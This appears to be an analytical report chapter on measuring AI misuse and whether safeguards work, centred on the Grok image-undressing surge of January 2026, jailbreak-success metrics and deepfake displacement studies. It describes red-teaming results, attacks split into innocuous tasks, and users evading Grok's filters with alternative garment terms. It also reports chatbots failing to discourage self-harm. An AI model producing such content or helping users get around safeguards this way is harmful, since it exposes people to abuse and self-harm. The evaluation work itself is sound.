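A provider could estimate its detection rate separately by having testers open a hundred accounts, imitate known kinds of misuse and count how many its monitoring finds. If it caught 20 of them last year and 60 this year, a rise in recorded cases from 200 to 300 would suggest that actual misuse had fallen by about half. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the testers imitate real misuse, and they will find it easier to copy old attacks than to invent the ones that monitoring misses.

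Epidemiologists use another method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many people have a disease when doctors see only some of the cases. It needs two independent searches. Suppose a classifier finds 200 abusive accounts, a team that reviews payment patterns finds 150, and 60 accounts are on both lists. The payment team has found 60 of the classifier's 200, or 30%. If it also finds 30% of all abusive accounts, the total is about 500. The two searches together found 290, so about 210 remain undetected.

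The calculation depends on the searches being independent. If both tend to miss the same skilful people, their lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. A provider would do better to compare methods that use different evidence.

### More use can hide a safer system

Recorded harm also depends on exposure, which is how much the system is used during the period counted. A chatbot with ten times as many users as last year could have twice as much misuse in total but only one-fifth as much per user.

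*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates harm and exposure separately and compares how fast each is changing. Its main example is conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages the person or fails to discourage them. This is a failure by the model, not misuse by the user, and it doesn't show that anyone came to harm afterwards, but the same calculation works for misuse.

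| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |

The total rose even though each conversation became less likely to go wrong, so someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the safeguards were getting worse. (The paper prints the last ratio upside down, as 3 divided by 1.7, but its result, 0.55, is about right.)

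Both totals are rough. OpenAI had published an estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, along with ratings of how well its models respond. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to all the main chatbots, although OpenAI's share of users was falling. OpenAI also based the ratings on conversations it chose because they were challenging. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates on such conversations can be hundreds of times higher than in ordinary traffic, so the true number of harmful replies may be far below 4 million.

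The trend is more believable than the totals, provided the overstatement was similar in both years. The team's simulation gives a 58.6% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 9.8% probability that both rose. In the remaining 31.6% of runs, the changes were too small to classify.

Yearly totals also don't show when the improvement happened. The team assumes that the share of poor replies stays at about 60% until July 2025, drops to 20% in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and is 8% from October. The estimated number of weekly US users rises from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Multiplying users by the share of poor replies suggests that chatbots would have given about as many harmful replies in December 2025 as in January 2024, with seven times as many users. The total for 2025 is high because most of the year came before the better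 models. An evaluator who wants to know whether a safeguard worked should therefore divide the data at the dates when the safeguard changed, rather than by calendar year.

Exposure is much harder to define for deliberate misuse. The number of users is a poor denominator if only one in 100,000 intends harm and that share is changing. The number of people who attempt misuse would be better, but attackers are hard to identify and failed attempts mostly go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams and could not classify either trend. They could classify the trend for fraud with cloned voices, but only by using the whole population at risk as the denominator instead of the people whom criminals had targeted, which they call a weak choice.

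### A successful jailbreak is not yet harm

Because harm is difficult to count, evaluators often count successful jailbreaks instead. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. The researchers used a group of small models to generate 225 attacks each on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, asking for instructions for explosives, a phishing email and help with breaking into a computer. An automated judge scored how fully each reply complied. One researcher then read every reply the judge had scored as a success and counted those with concrete steps that someone could use to cause harm.

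| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated judge: attack succeeded | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Human reader: actionable harmful content | 45.8% | 0% |
| Two other graders that scored every reply | 42.7% and 44.0% | 11.6% and 4.9% |
| A third grader, which declined to score some replies | 13.6% | 1.9% |

The automated judge scored attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful 40% of the time, but the human reader found nothing usable in any of those 90 replies. Some reinterpreted the question and answered it harmlessly, or gave general educational information with warnings. Others were refusals written in the format the attacker had requested, and the judge mistook them for compliance.

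The zero depends on one person, who read each reply once and kept no record of individual decisions, so nobody can calculate how often a second reader would have agreed. The reader also skipped replies that the judge had scored as failures, and some of those may have contained something harmful. As a check, three automated graders applied a published rubric to the replies and rated between 1.9% and 11.6% of Claude's as harmful, or roughly 4 to 26 replies. The rubric counts partial help, which the human reader did not, so the results are compatible. Overall, the attacks got little or nothing useful from Claude Sonnet 4 and a great deal from GPT-4o. Both models are now out of date. Riegler and colleagues expect newer models to show a similar gap between the two kinds of measure, but not the same percentages.

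Over 15 rounds, the attacks' success rate against Claude, as scored by the automated judge, rose from 6.7% to 46.7%, but the human reader found no actionable content from any round. A company that measured harm by this rate would have recorded a sevenfold increase, even though the amount of usable help had not changed. It might then have tightened a safeguard that was already working, making the system somewhat less useful to legitimate users.

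Even a usable answer leads to harm only if someone wants to use it, follows it correctly and avoids being caught. The answer may also contain mistakes. Riegler and colleagues cite earlier research in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy on reasoning tasks by as much as 92%. The answer may also add nothing to what the person could find elsewhere, and Anthropic's proposed draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives a score of zero when a publicly available tool would produce an equivalent result about as easily.

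Counting jailbreaks can also make a system look safer than it is. GTG-1002 got much of its help by splitting attacks into ordinary technical tasks, and a scammer who asks for a polite letter in good English doesn't need a jailbreak. A provider could stop every known jailbreak without preventing either kind of misuse.

### What the records of harm leave out

Companies' threat reports contain the most detail about how criminals use AI, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often misuse occurs. A report covers only cases that the company detected, investigated and chose to publish. If Anthropic's next study of cyber misuse described twice as many banned accounts as its last one, the cause could be more crime, more investigators or a decision to write a longer report. A company also can't see what happens on other providers' systems or on open-weight models that people run themselves.

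Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more numerous, and harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 440,000 reports involving AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024, according to Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. Nobody thinks such misuse is rare, but such a large and rapid increase is probably due in part to changes in who reports and what they count. For example, developers can scan their training data for known abuse images. If one large company began doing this and reported every match under an AI category, the total could rise by hundreds of thousands without any new misuse of a model. A breakdown by reporting company and type of material would resolve much of this uncertainty.

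These reports also miss images that offenders generate on their own computers and never upload. Kale and colleagues describe offenders who retrain open-weight image models on abuse material, where no provider's safeguards apply. When such an image is found, it may be impossible to tell which model produced it, and therefore whether the model had a safeguard or whose safeguard failed.

Adherence is also unusually hard to measure here. Asking a model to produce such images is illegal in the United States even as a test, so developers either test with substitute concepts or don't test at all. A researcher would therefore be comparing an indirect measure of the safeguard with an unreliable count of the harm. Surveys of victims avoid some of the reporting problem. In one that Kale and colleagues cite, 1 in 17 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nude images. Asking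 the same question every year would show a trend that doesn't depend on how hard companies look, but it wouldn't identify the systems involved.

Public incident databases cover a wider range of harms, drawn mostly from news stories. Before a harm appears in one, somebody has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and decide that it is in scope. A case can fail at the recognition stage if, for example, a pensioner loses her savings to a well-written email and has no way of knowing that a chatbot wrote it. If half of the remaining cases passed each of the six stages, only 1 in 64 harms would be recorded. If public interest then raised the share that people disclose from a half to three-quarters, the count would rise by 50% with no change in harm. Mengesha and colleagues find that the cases most likely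 to be recorded are sudden, dramatic ones with vocal, English-speaking victims.

Raw incident counts can be misleading. Their search for self-harm cases in the OECD's incident monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the team removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups news reports only if they appear within four days of one another, which creates some of the duplicates. For example, a lawsuit can appear as a new incident months after the death it concerns.

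The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers, had 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Two of the 2025 entries, one about chatbot characters and one based on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, pushed the estimated number of harms for the year above 10,000. OpenAI's disclosure thus made the record look thousands of times worse, while companies that published no such figures did not raise the count. Just 123 named people supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, so recorded harm would fall if a few of them lost interest.

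Legal reporting duties will fill only some of these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but neither it nor California's SB 53 requires public disclosure of incidents.

Court cases provide better evidence about individual harms because lawyers can obtain chat logs and internal messages that no journalist has seen, but the cases arrive late. Suppose there are 100 AI-assisted frauds a month until a new safeguard in January cuts them to 50, and each fraud takes 14 months to reach court. Courts will still receive 100 new cases a month through February of the following year. An analyst who counts cases by filing date will see no benefit for over a year, and may well attribute the eventual fall to a later change.

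Sorting the same cases by the date of the fraud creates the opposite error. The most recent months will always look safe because most of their cases haven't reached court yet, so a new safeguard will seem to have worked whether it did or not. A fairer comparison of the periods before and after the safeguard was introduced counts only cases that reach court within a fixed time of the fraud, such as 18 months. That comparison can't be completed until 18 months after the last fraud in the sample, by which time the company has probably replaced both the model and the safeguard.

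## Has misuse fallen where safeguards were tightened?

In January 2026, the social media platform X twice tightened its safeguards on Grok while people were still misusing it. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, which owned X and is now part of SpaceXAI. The case is unusual because outsiders counted the images that Grok posted in public both before and after the changes. Anyone can count such images within hours, whereas court cases about misuse take months or years to appear.

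### Grok's public account

An X user could reply to someone's photo, tag Grok's account and ask for an altered version, which the account then posted publicly. Requests to undress people grew during December 2025 and surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used an analytics company's data to count the account's images. In the nine days before Musk's posts, the account posted 311,762 images. In the nine days from 31 December, it posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many. By a conservative estimate, at least 41% of these were sexualised images of women.

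*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, describes 20,000 Grok images collected between 25 December and 1 January without any filter for content. People wore minimal clothing in 53% of them, and users had obtained these images with simple requests, without needing jailbreaks. X's terms of service already prohibited sexual content made without consent, according to *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience. Adherence to that written rule was therefore very low. AI Forensics writes that the system "worked as intended", which may be true of the software xAI chose to build.

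Genevieve Oh, a social media researcher, counted the account's images for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that she found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone. These made up 85% of everything Grok posted, according to Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (2026). The five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour.

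On 9 January X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users, and on 14 January it announced a technical block. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

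| Date | Change by X | Measure of Grok's public account | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December–1 January | None | 53% of images show minimal clothing | AI Forensics |
| 5–6 January | None | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour | Oh |
| 7 January | None | Over 7,700 an hour | Oh |
| About 9 January | Paying users only | Over 1,500 harmful images an hour | Oh |
| 13–14 January | Block announced on the 14th | Under 10% show minimal clothing | AI Forensics |

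Figures can be safely compared only if they come from the same person or organisation. Oh's numbers for 5 and 6 January work out at about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, whereas the total in Conger and colleagues' article works out at roughly 20,000 an hour over nine days. CIR searched by keyword and found 1,641 requests during one hour on 7 January, a day when Oh counted over 7,700 images an hour. The methods evidently differ in how much they pick up, and the sources also define a harmful image differently.

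### The paywall

Oh's count fell by about 80%, from over 7,700 an hour to over 1,500. Tenbarge reports both figures in *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* but doesn't say exactly when Oh made the second count. An unsigned news summary from The Gentle Light, *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, places the second count after the paywall.

We would expect a fall of that size if X had simply removed the users who didn't pay. AI Forensics found that verified users, who generally pay for that status, made 22% of Grok's images before the restriction and virtually all afterwards. If they had carried on as before and everyone else had stopped, the rate would have fallen from 7,700 images an hour to about 1,700. On this reading, the paywall kept out most of the people misusing Grok and had no effect on the rest, which would make sense because it didn't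 limit what subscribers could ask for.

The Gentle Light gives another figure that doesn't fit so well. It puts harmful images at about 60% of Grok's public output after the paywall, down from the 85% Oh found a few days earlier. If so, harmless images fell only from about 1,200 to 1,000 an hour, while harmful ones fell by more than three-quarters. Excluding free users should have cut both kinds by similar proportions, unless paying users requested a different mix of images. An unannounced filter or a growing fear of being identified could explain the difference, but so could an error in the 60% figure, and I would not rely much on an unsigned summary.

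Journalists who looked at the account then got a similar impression. EUobserver noticed an apparent decline on 9 January, though images for paying users still appeared in public. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "pretty leaky". A month's access cost €9.39, which would deter someone who wanted to try the feature once but hardly anyone determined to humiliate a particular woman.

Requiring payment might still help enforcement. CIR argues that banned users will find it harder to return if they have to supply new billing details. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert quoted by Nolan, replies that people can easily give false information or use temporary payment methods. Neither gives figures on how many abusers X identified or kept out.

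### The technical block

The main evidence that the block reduced misuse is that AI Forensics' measure fell from around half of images to under 10%. A share is more useful than a count here because it doesn't fall just because fewer people use the account. But it would fall even without the block if users lost interest in undressing people and kept asking for other pictures.

The timing also makes it unclear whether the block caused the fall, because the share had already fallen by 13 and 14 January, at or just before the announcement. X may have switched the block on before announcing it, or an earlier change may have been responsible. AI Forensics concludes only that the figures suggest "some safeguards" on X.

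Grok's responses to particular requests are better evidence that the block itself worked. A week after the announcement, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok was largely ignoring requests to put women in bikinis, which it had previously fulfilled, but was still producing images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A rule that follows the names of garments too closely will be easy to get around.

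In April, NBC News found dozens of sexual images and videos of real people that had appeared on X over the previous month. Many showed women in towels, sports bras or skintight costumes, and users had made them while trying to get past the January restrictions. Dozens in a month is far fewer than the earlier 1,500 an hour, although journalists will have found only some of the images. Mass public posting had probably stopped, while a smaller number of persistent users had adapted.

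### Other reasons for the fall

The surge began with a joke Musk posted, and surges set off by a celebrity's joke tend to fade. Before his post, the account produced only about 1,400 images of any kind an hour, according to Conger and colleagues. Comparing the peak with a later week will therefore show a fall, whatever X did in between.

Oh's counts are some evidence that fading interest doesn't fully explain the drop. The hourly number was still rising two days before the paywall, from 6,700 to 7,700, and then fell by four-fifths within days. It would be quite a coincidence if people had lost interest just then. This argument is much weaker for the technical block, because by 13 January interest had several more days to fade and most users had already lost access.

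Users also had new reasons to be afraid of misusing Grok. France opened an investigation on 2 January, and Musk warned the next day that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation on 12 January. News reports may frighten some users, but others may learn from them that the feature exists. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the weekend of 10 and 11 January, which cut off users there regardless of any safeguard.

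Faster deletion could also have lowered the numbers, because outsiders can sample only the posts that X leaves up. If X had begun removing abusive images within minutes, fewer would have appeared in AI Forensics' second sample even if Grok had generated just as many. That would still have helped the victims, but the decline would have come from platform moderation rather than a safeguard on the model.

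### Grok's website and app

All of these counts cover only images the account posted publicly. The January restrictions applied mainly to Grok on X, and Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still let people generate pictures without subscribing. Grok's website didn't require a login when CIR tried it. A CIR staff member uploaded a childhood photo of themselves, and Grok edited it to show the child in a bikini.

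This was a failure of coverage, because a user could avoid the restrictions by opening a different page.

On 19 January, five days after X announced the block, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok. The overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, and some of the images showed political figures or people who may have been minors. In *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, Desmarais took this as a sign that misuse had continued despite the new safeguards. It shows at least that Grok could still produce such images.

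AI Forensics' brief can't show how much misuse had moved from X to Grok's website and app. It gives no matching figure from before the paywall and doesn't explain how the team chose the conversations. Grok had also offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since August 2025, so some of the 2,000 conversations may involve invented adults and have no real victim. Measuring displacement would require counting requests to undress real people on the website and app in the first half of January, and only xAI has those logs.

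Harmful images on the public account fell by about 6,200 an hour between Oh's two later counts. The size of the benefit depends heavily on how many images users made privately instead, which is unknown. If they made half of the 6,200 privately, the true reduction was about 3,100 an hour.

Even if users moved from Grok's public account to its website and app, the harm would have changed. According to AI Forensics, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts, so a victim and her followers could see the altered picture directly under the original. They would see a privately generated image only if the user posted it somewhere. However, AI Forensics also found that the website and app produced far more explicit images than the public account did.

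### A falling count and a failed test

Reuters tested the safeguards more directly after X announced its curbs. Nine reporters gave Grok prompts, some with an explicit warning that the person in the photo did not consent. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) found that Grok still generated sexualized images. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that it did so for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. With so few prompts, the fall from 82% to 67% could easily be chance.

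Yet the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, an account of the same test, says that Grok's public account was no longer producing "the same flood". Public misuse had therefore dropped a great deal even though adherence looked very poor on the test. Both could be true if the reporters used the private chatbot, where Particle.news says Grok was still producing prohibited content. Public misuse could also have dropped because fewer people were asking for such images.

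In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that WIRED had found that Grok's own site still hosted such images among its public creations. xAI removed the ones the reporters had found.

OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused comparable requests in the Reuters test. CIR also compares Grok with two rivals, ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana. ChatGPT filters unsafe prompts before it generates an image, and Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content. CIR says people had abused both "far less visibly" at scale than Grok, and infers that even basic safeguards can stem abuse.

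That inference is plausible, but abuse of the two rivals would be harder to see even if it were common, because neither automatically posts its pictures under a stranger's photo on a large social network. The systems may also attract different users.

CIR's sample of requests provides somewhat better support. More than half contained similar or repeated phrases whose only purpose was to undress or degrade someone, and a simple filter could have blocked many of them immediately. Users would eventually have found other words. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were already using to make child abuse material. A phrase filter would therefore have reduced casual misuse quickly, but it would have needed constant maintenance to do much about the worst misuse.

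### When a deepfake site closed

Public forums make it easier to study whether people who lose one source of abusive images go to another. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined what happened after two events in 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for deepfake pornography, shut down after a service provider cut it off.

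Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also studied three other sites: 4chan and two they left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. For each site, they counted weekly posts in the section where people share or request deepfakes. They compared this count with a synthetic control, a mix of the site's other pornographic sections weighted to closely track the deepfake section before the House vote. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect.

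To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it had been the one affected. The result counts as strong evidence if none of those sections shows as large a gap.

| Site and section | Average weekly gap in posts after the vote | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 |
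| Website B, fakes | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.100 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also read the text of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section and judged that 86% were requests for deepfakes. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates. They conclude that the law and the closure moved activity between sites without suppressing it.

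This design is better than anything available for Grok because it has a comparison group. A general rise in traffic to Website A, for example, would also affect the site's other sections and so largely cancel out in the comparison. The evidence for displacement is still weaker than the conclusion suggests.

The rise on Website A began in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British online safety deadline that month, but they can't tell which. For 4chan, the lowest p-value possible with ten sections is 0.10, so the test could not have reached the usual 5% significance level. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote.

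A more basic problem is that AI image tools kept improving during 2025. Better tools would increase the number of deepfakes but barely affect other kinds of pornography, so the synthetic control can't remove their effect. Website B's results fit this explanation. Posts rose in the "AI-generated" category, which can include pictures that show no real person, but not significantly in "fakes" or "celebrities", which are closer to the abuse in question. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that users may have changed how they tagged their posts.

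The increases also look too large to come only from users migrating from MrDeepfakes. That site had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or around 130 a week, and the estimated rise on Website A alone is more than five times that. Unless former MrDeepfakes users became far more active, most of the increase must have come from other people. The safer conclusion is that closing a leading site and passing a law did not visibly reduce activity elsewhere.

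### Displacement to models that anyone can run

Civitai, a website where people share image models and their output, restricted tools for making deepfakes in May 2025 by banning content depicting real people. The forums in Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study kept growing over the following months, although *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a news report from that May which called the ban a "major blow" to the deepfake trade. The ban could not affect models that people had already downloaded.

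Older attempts to close online markets had similar results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe how two large sites for sex advertising closed in 2018, shortly after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visits increased significantly on offshore sites. They also cite similar findings for dark web markets and cybercriminal services. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its own deepfake forum.

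Some research has found that bans reduced activity and abuse on the platform that imposed them, though not necessarily overall.

The Grok surge and the forums probably involved different kinds of people. Grok's output rose fourteenfold in days, when the feature was free and took one short reply to use, so most of the new users can't have been very committed. Someone who registers on a specialist forum and asks a stranger to alter a classmate's photo has already made more effort. A paywall or a simple filter may stop most of the first group but few of the second. If so, tightening a safeguard will reduce the total number of abusive images more than it reduces the most deliberate abuse.

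### Which systems will people use for serious harm?

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, predicted in July 2026 that any major misuse incident in the near or medium term would almost certainly involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards. His prediction is also about displacement, because it assumes that attackers either start with systems that have weaker safeguards or end up using them.

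The differences between systems are large enough for attackers to exploit. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, automatically generated more than a thousand versions of a range of harmful prompts. It found 448 working jailbreaks for Grok models and 249 for Gemini, but none for the Claude and GPT models it tested. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that jailbreaks vary in severity, so the counts are not a full assessment of Gemini's safety. FAR.AI warned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed against the Claude and GPT models.

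Grok did worst on that test and was also used for the largest known burst of public image abuse. This fits Casper's prediction, but the evidence comes from one company, and the test used text prompts about subjects such as cyberattacks and weapons. Grok's public posting of every image probably contributed at least as much to the scale of the January abuse as its weak refusals did.

Some evidence also supports the opposite expectation, that determined people will get what they want from well-guarded systems, as GAO's investigators and GTG-1002 did. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found evidence that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used six AI systems, including ChatGPT and Claude as well as Grok and DeepSeek, to plan violent attacks.

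A group that already uses six systems has little need to find a new one when one refuses, because its members can put the same question to another. To test Casper's prediction, an investigator would need to know which system gave the useful answer and which ones had refused first, and a list of the systems a group has used doesn't include that.

Which side is right probably depends on how much ability the task requires. A weak, unguarded image model can produce a fake nude from someone's photo, so an abuser has no reason to struggle with a better-protected one. For a difficult network intrusion, the most capable model may be worth a week of jailbreak attempts or the price of a stolen API key. Casper could therefore be right about most misuse but wrong about cases where a leading model can do something no weaker system can.

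### A trial that randomised access to AI

Randomised trials avoid most of the problems in the Grok case because they assign access to AI at random. In a 2026 trial, 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

The two groups were nearly equal in size, and those percentages correspond to four people in one and five in the other. Results based on so few people are consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or nearly tripling it. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI did not help novices with the task.

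The trial is weaker still as evidence about safeguards. If participants used models with their usual protections, the low completion rate might be due to refusals, or only to how hard laboratory work is for beginners. If the protections were off, the result is not evidence about them. In Clymer and colleagues' model, a safeguard's effect is the difference between p_pre (AI without the safeguard) and p_post (AI with it), but the trial compares only one of these with p_none (no AI).

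Measuring the effect of the safeguards would take a third group, so that some novices had a model with safeguards and others had the same model without them. If 6% could complete the task without safeguards and 3% with them, researchers would need roughly 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With an easier task that 60% could complete without safeguards and 30% with them, about 40 in each group would be enough, but success on an easier task is weaker evidence of the ability to cause serious harm.

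### How well each comparison isolates the safeguard

The table ranks the evidence by how much of the difference in outcome one can reasonably attribute to a safeguard on an AI system.

| Rank | Comparison | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oh's hourly counts around Grok's paywall | A sudden fall of about the size that excluding free users would produce | Covers public posts only |
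| 2 | AI Forensics' share of images before and after the block | Doesn't depend on total use | Interest, users and deletion may have changed too |
| 3 | Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's forum study | Has a comparison group | Tests a law and a site closure |
| 4 | CIR's comparison of Grok with rival chatbots | The systems' safeguards clearly differed | So did their users and the visibility of their output |
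| 5 | The laboratory trial | Assigned people at random | Did not compare safeguards |

The two best-designed comparisons rank third and fifth because they tested something other than a change in a model's safeguards. The comparisons that involved such a change had no control group.

X could have produced better evidence from its own records. Part of the January block applied only in countries where the images were illegal, so users elsewhere saw the same weeks of publicity without facing that restriction. The company could compare how often users in each group of countries requested and received such images, and check whether blocked users then opened Grok's website or app. Some users would have hidden their location with a VPN, which would make the block look less effective than it was. The comparison would still control for the fad and most of the news coverage, and it would include private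 use, which outsiders can't count.
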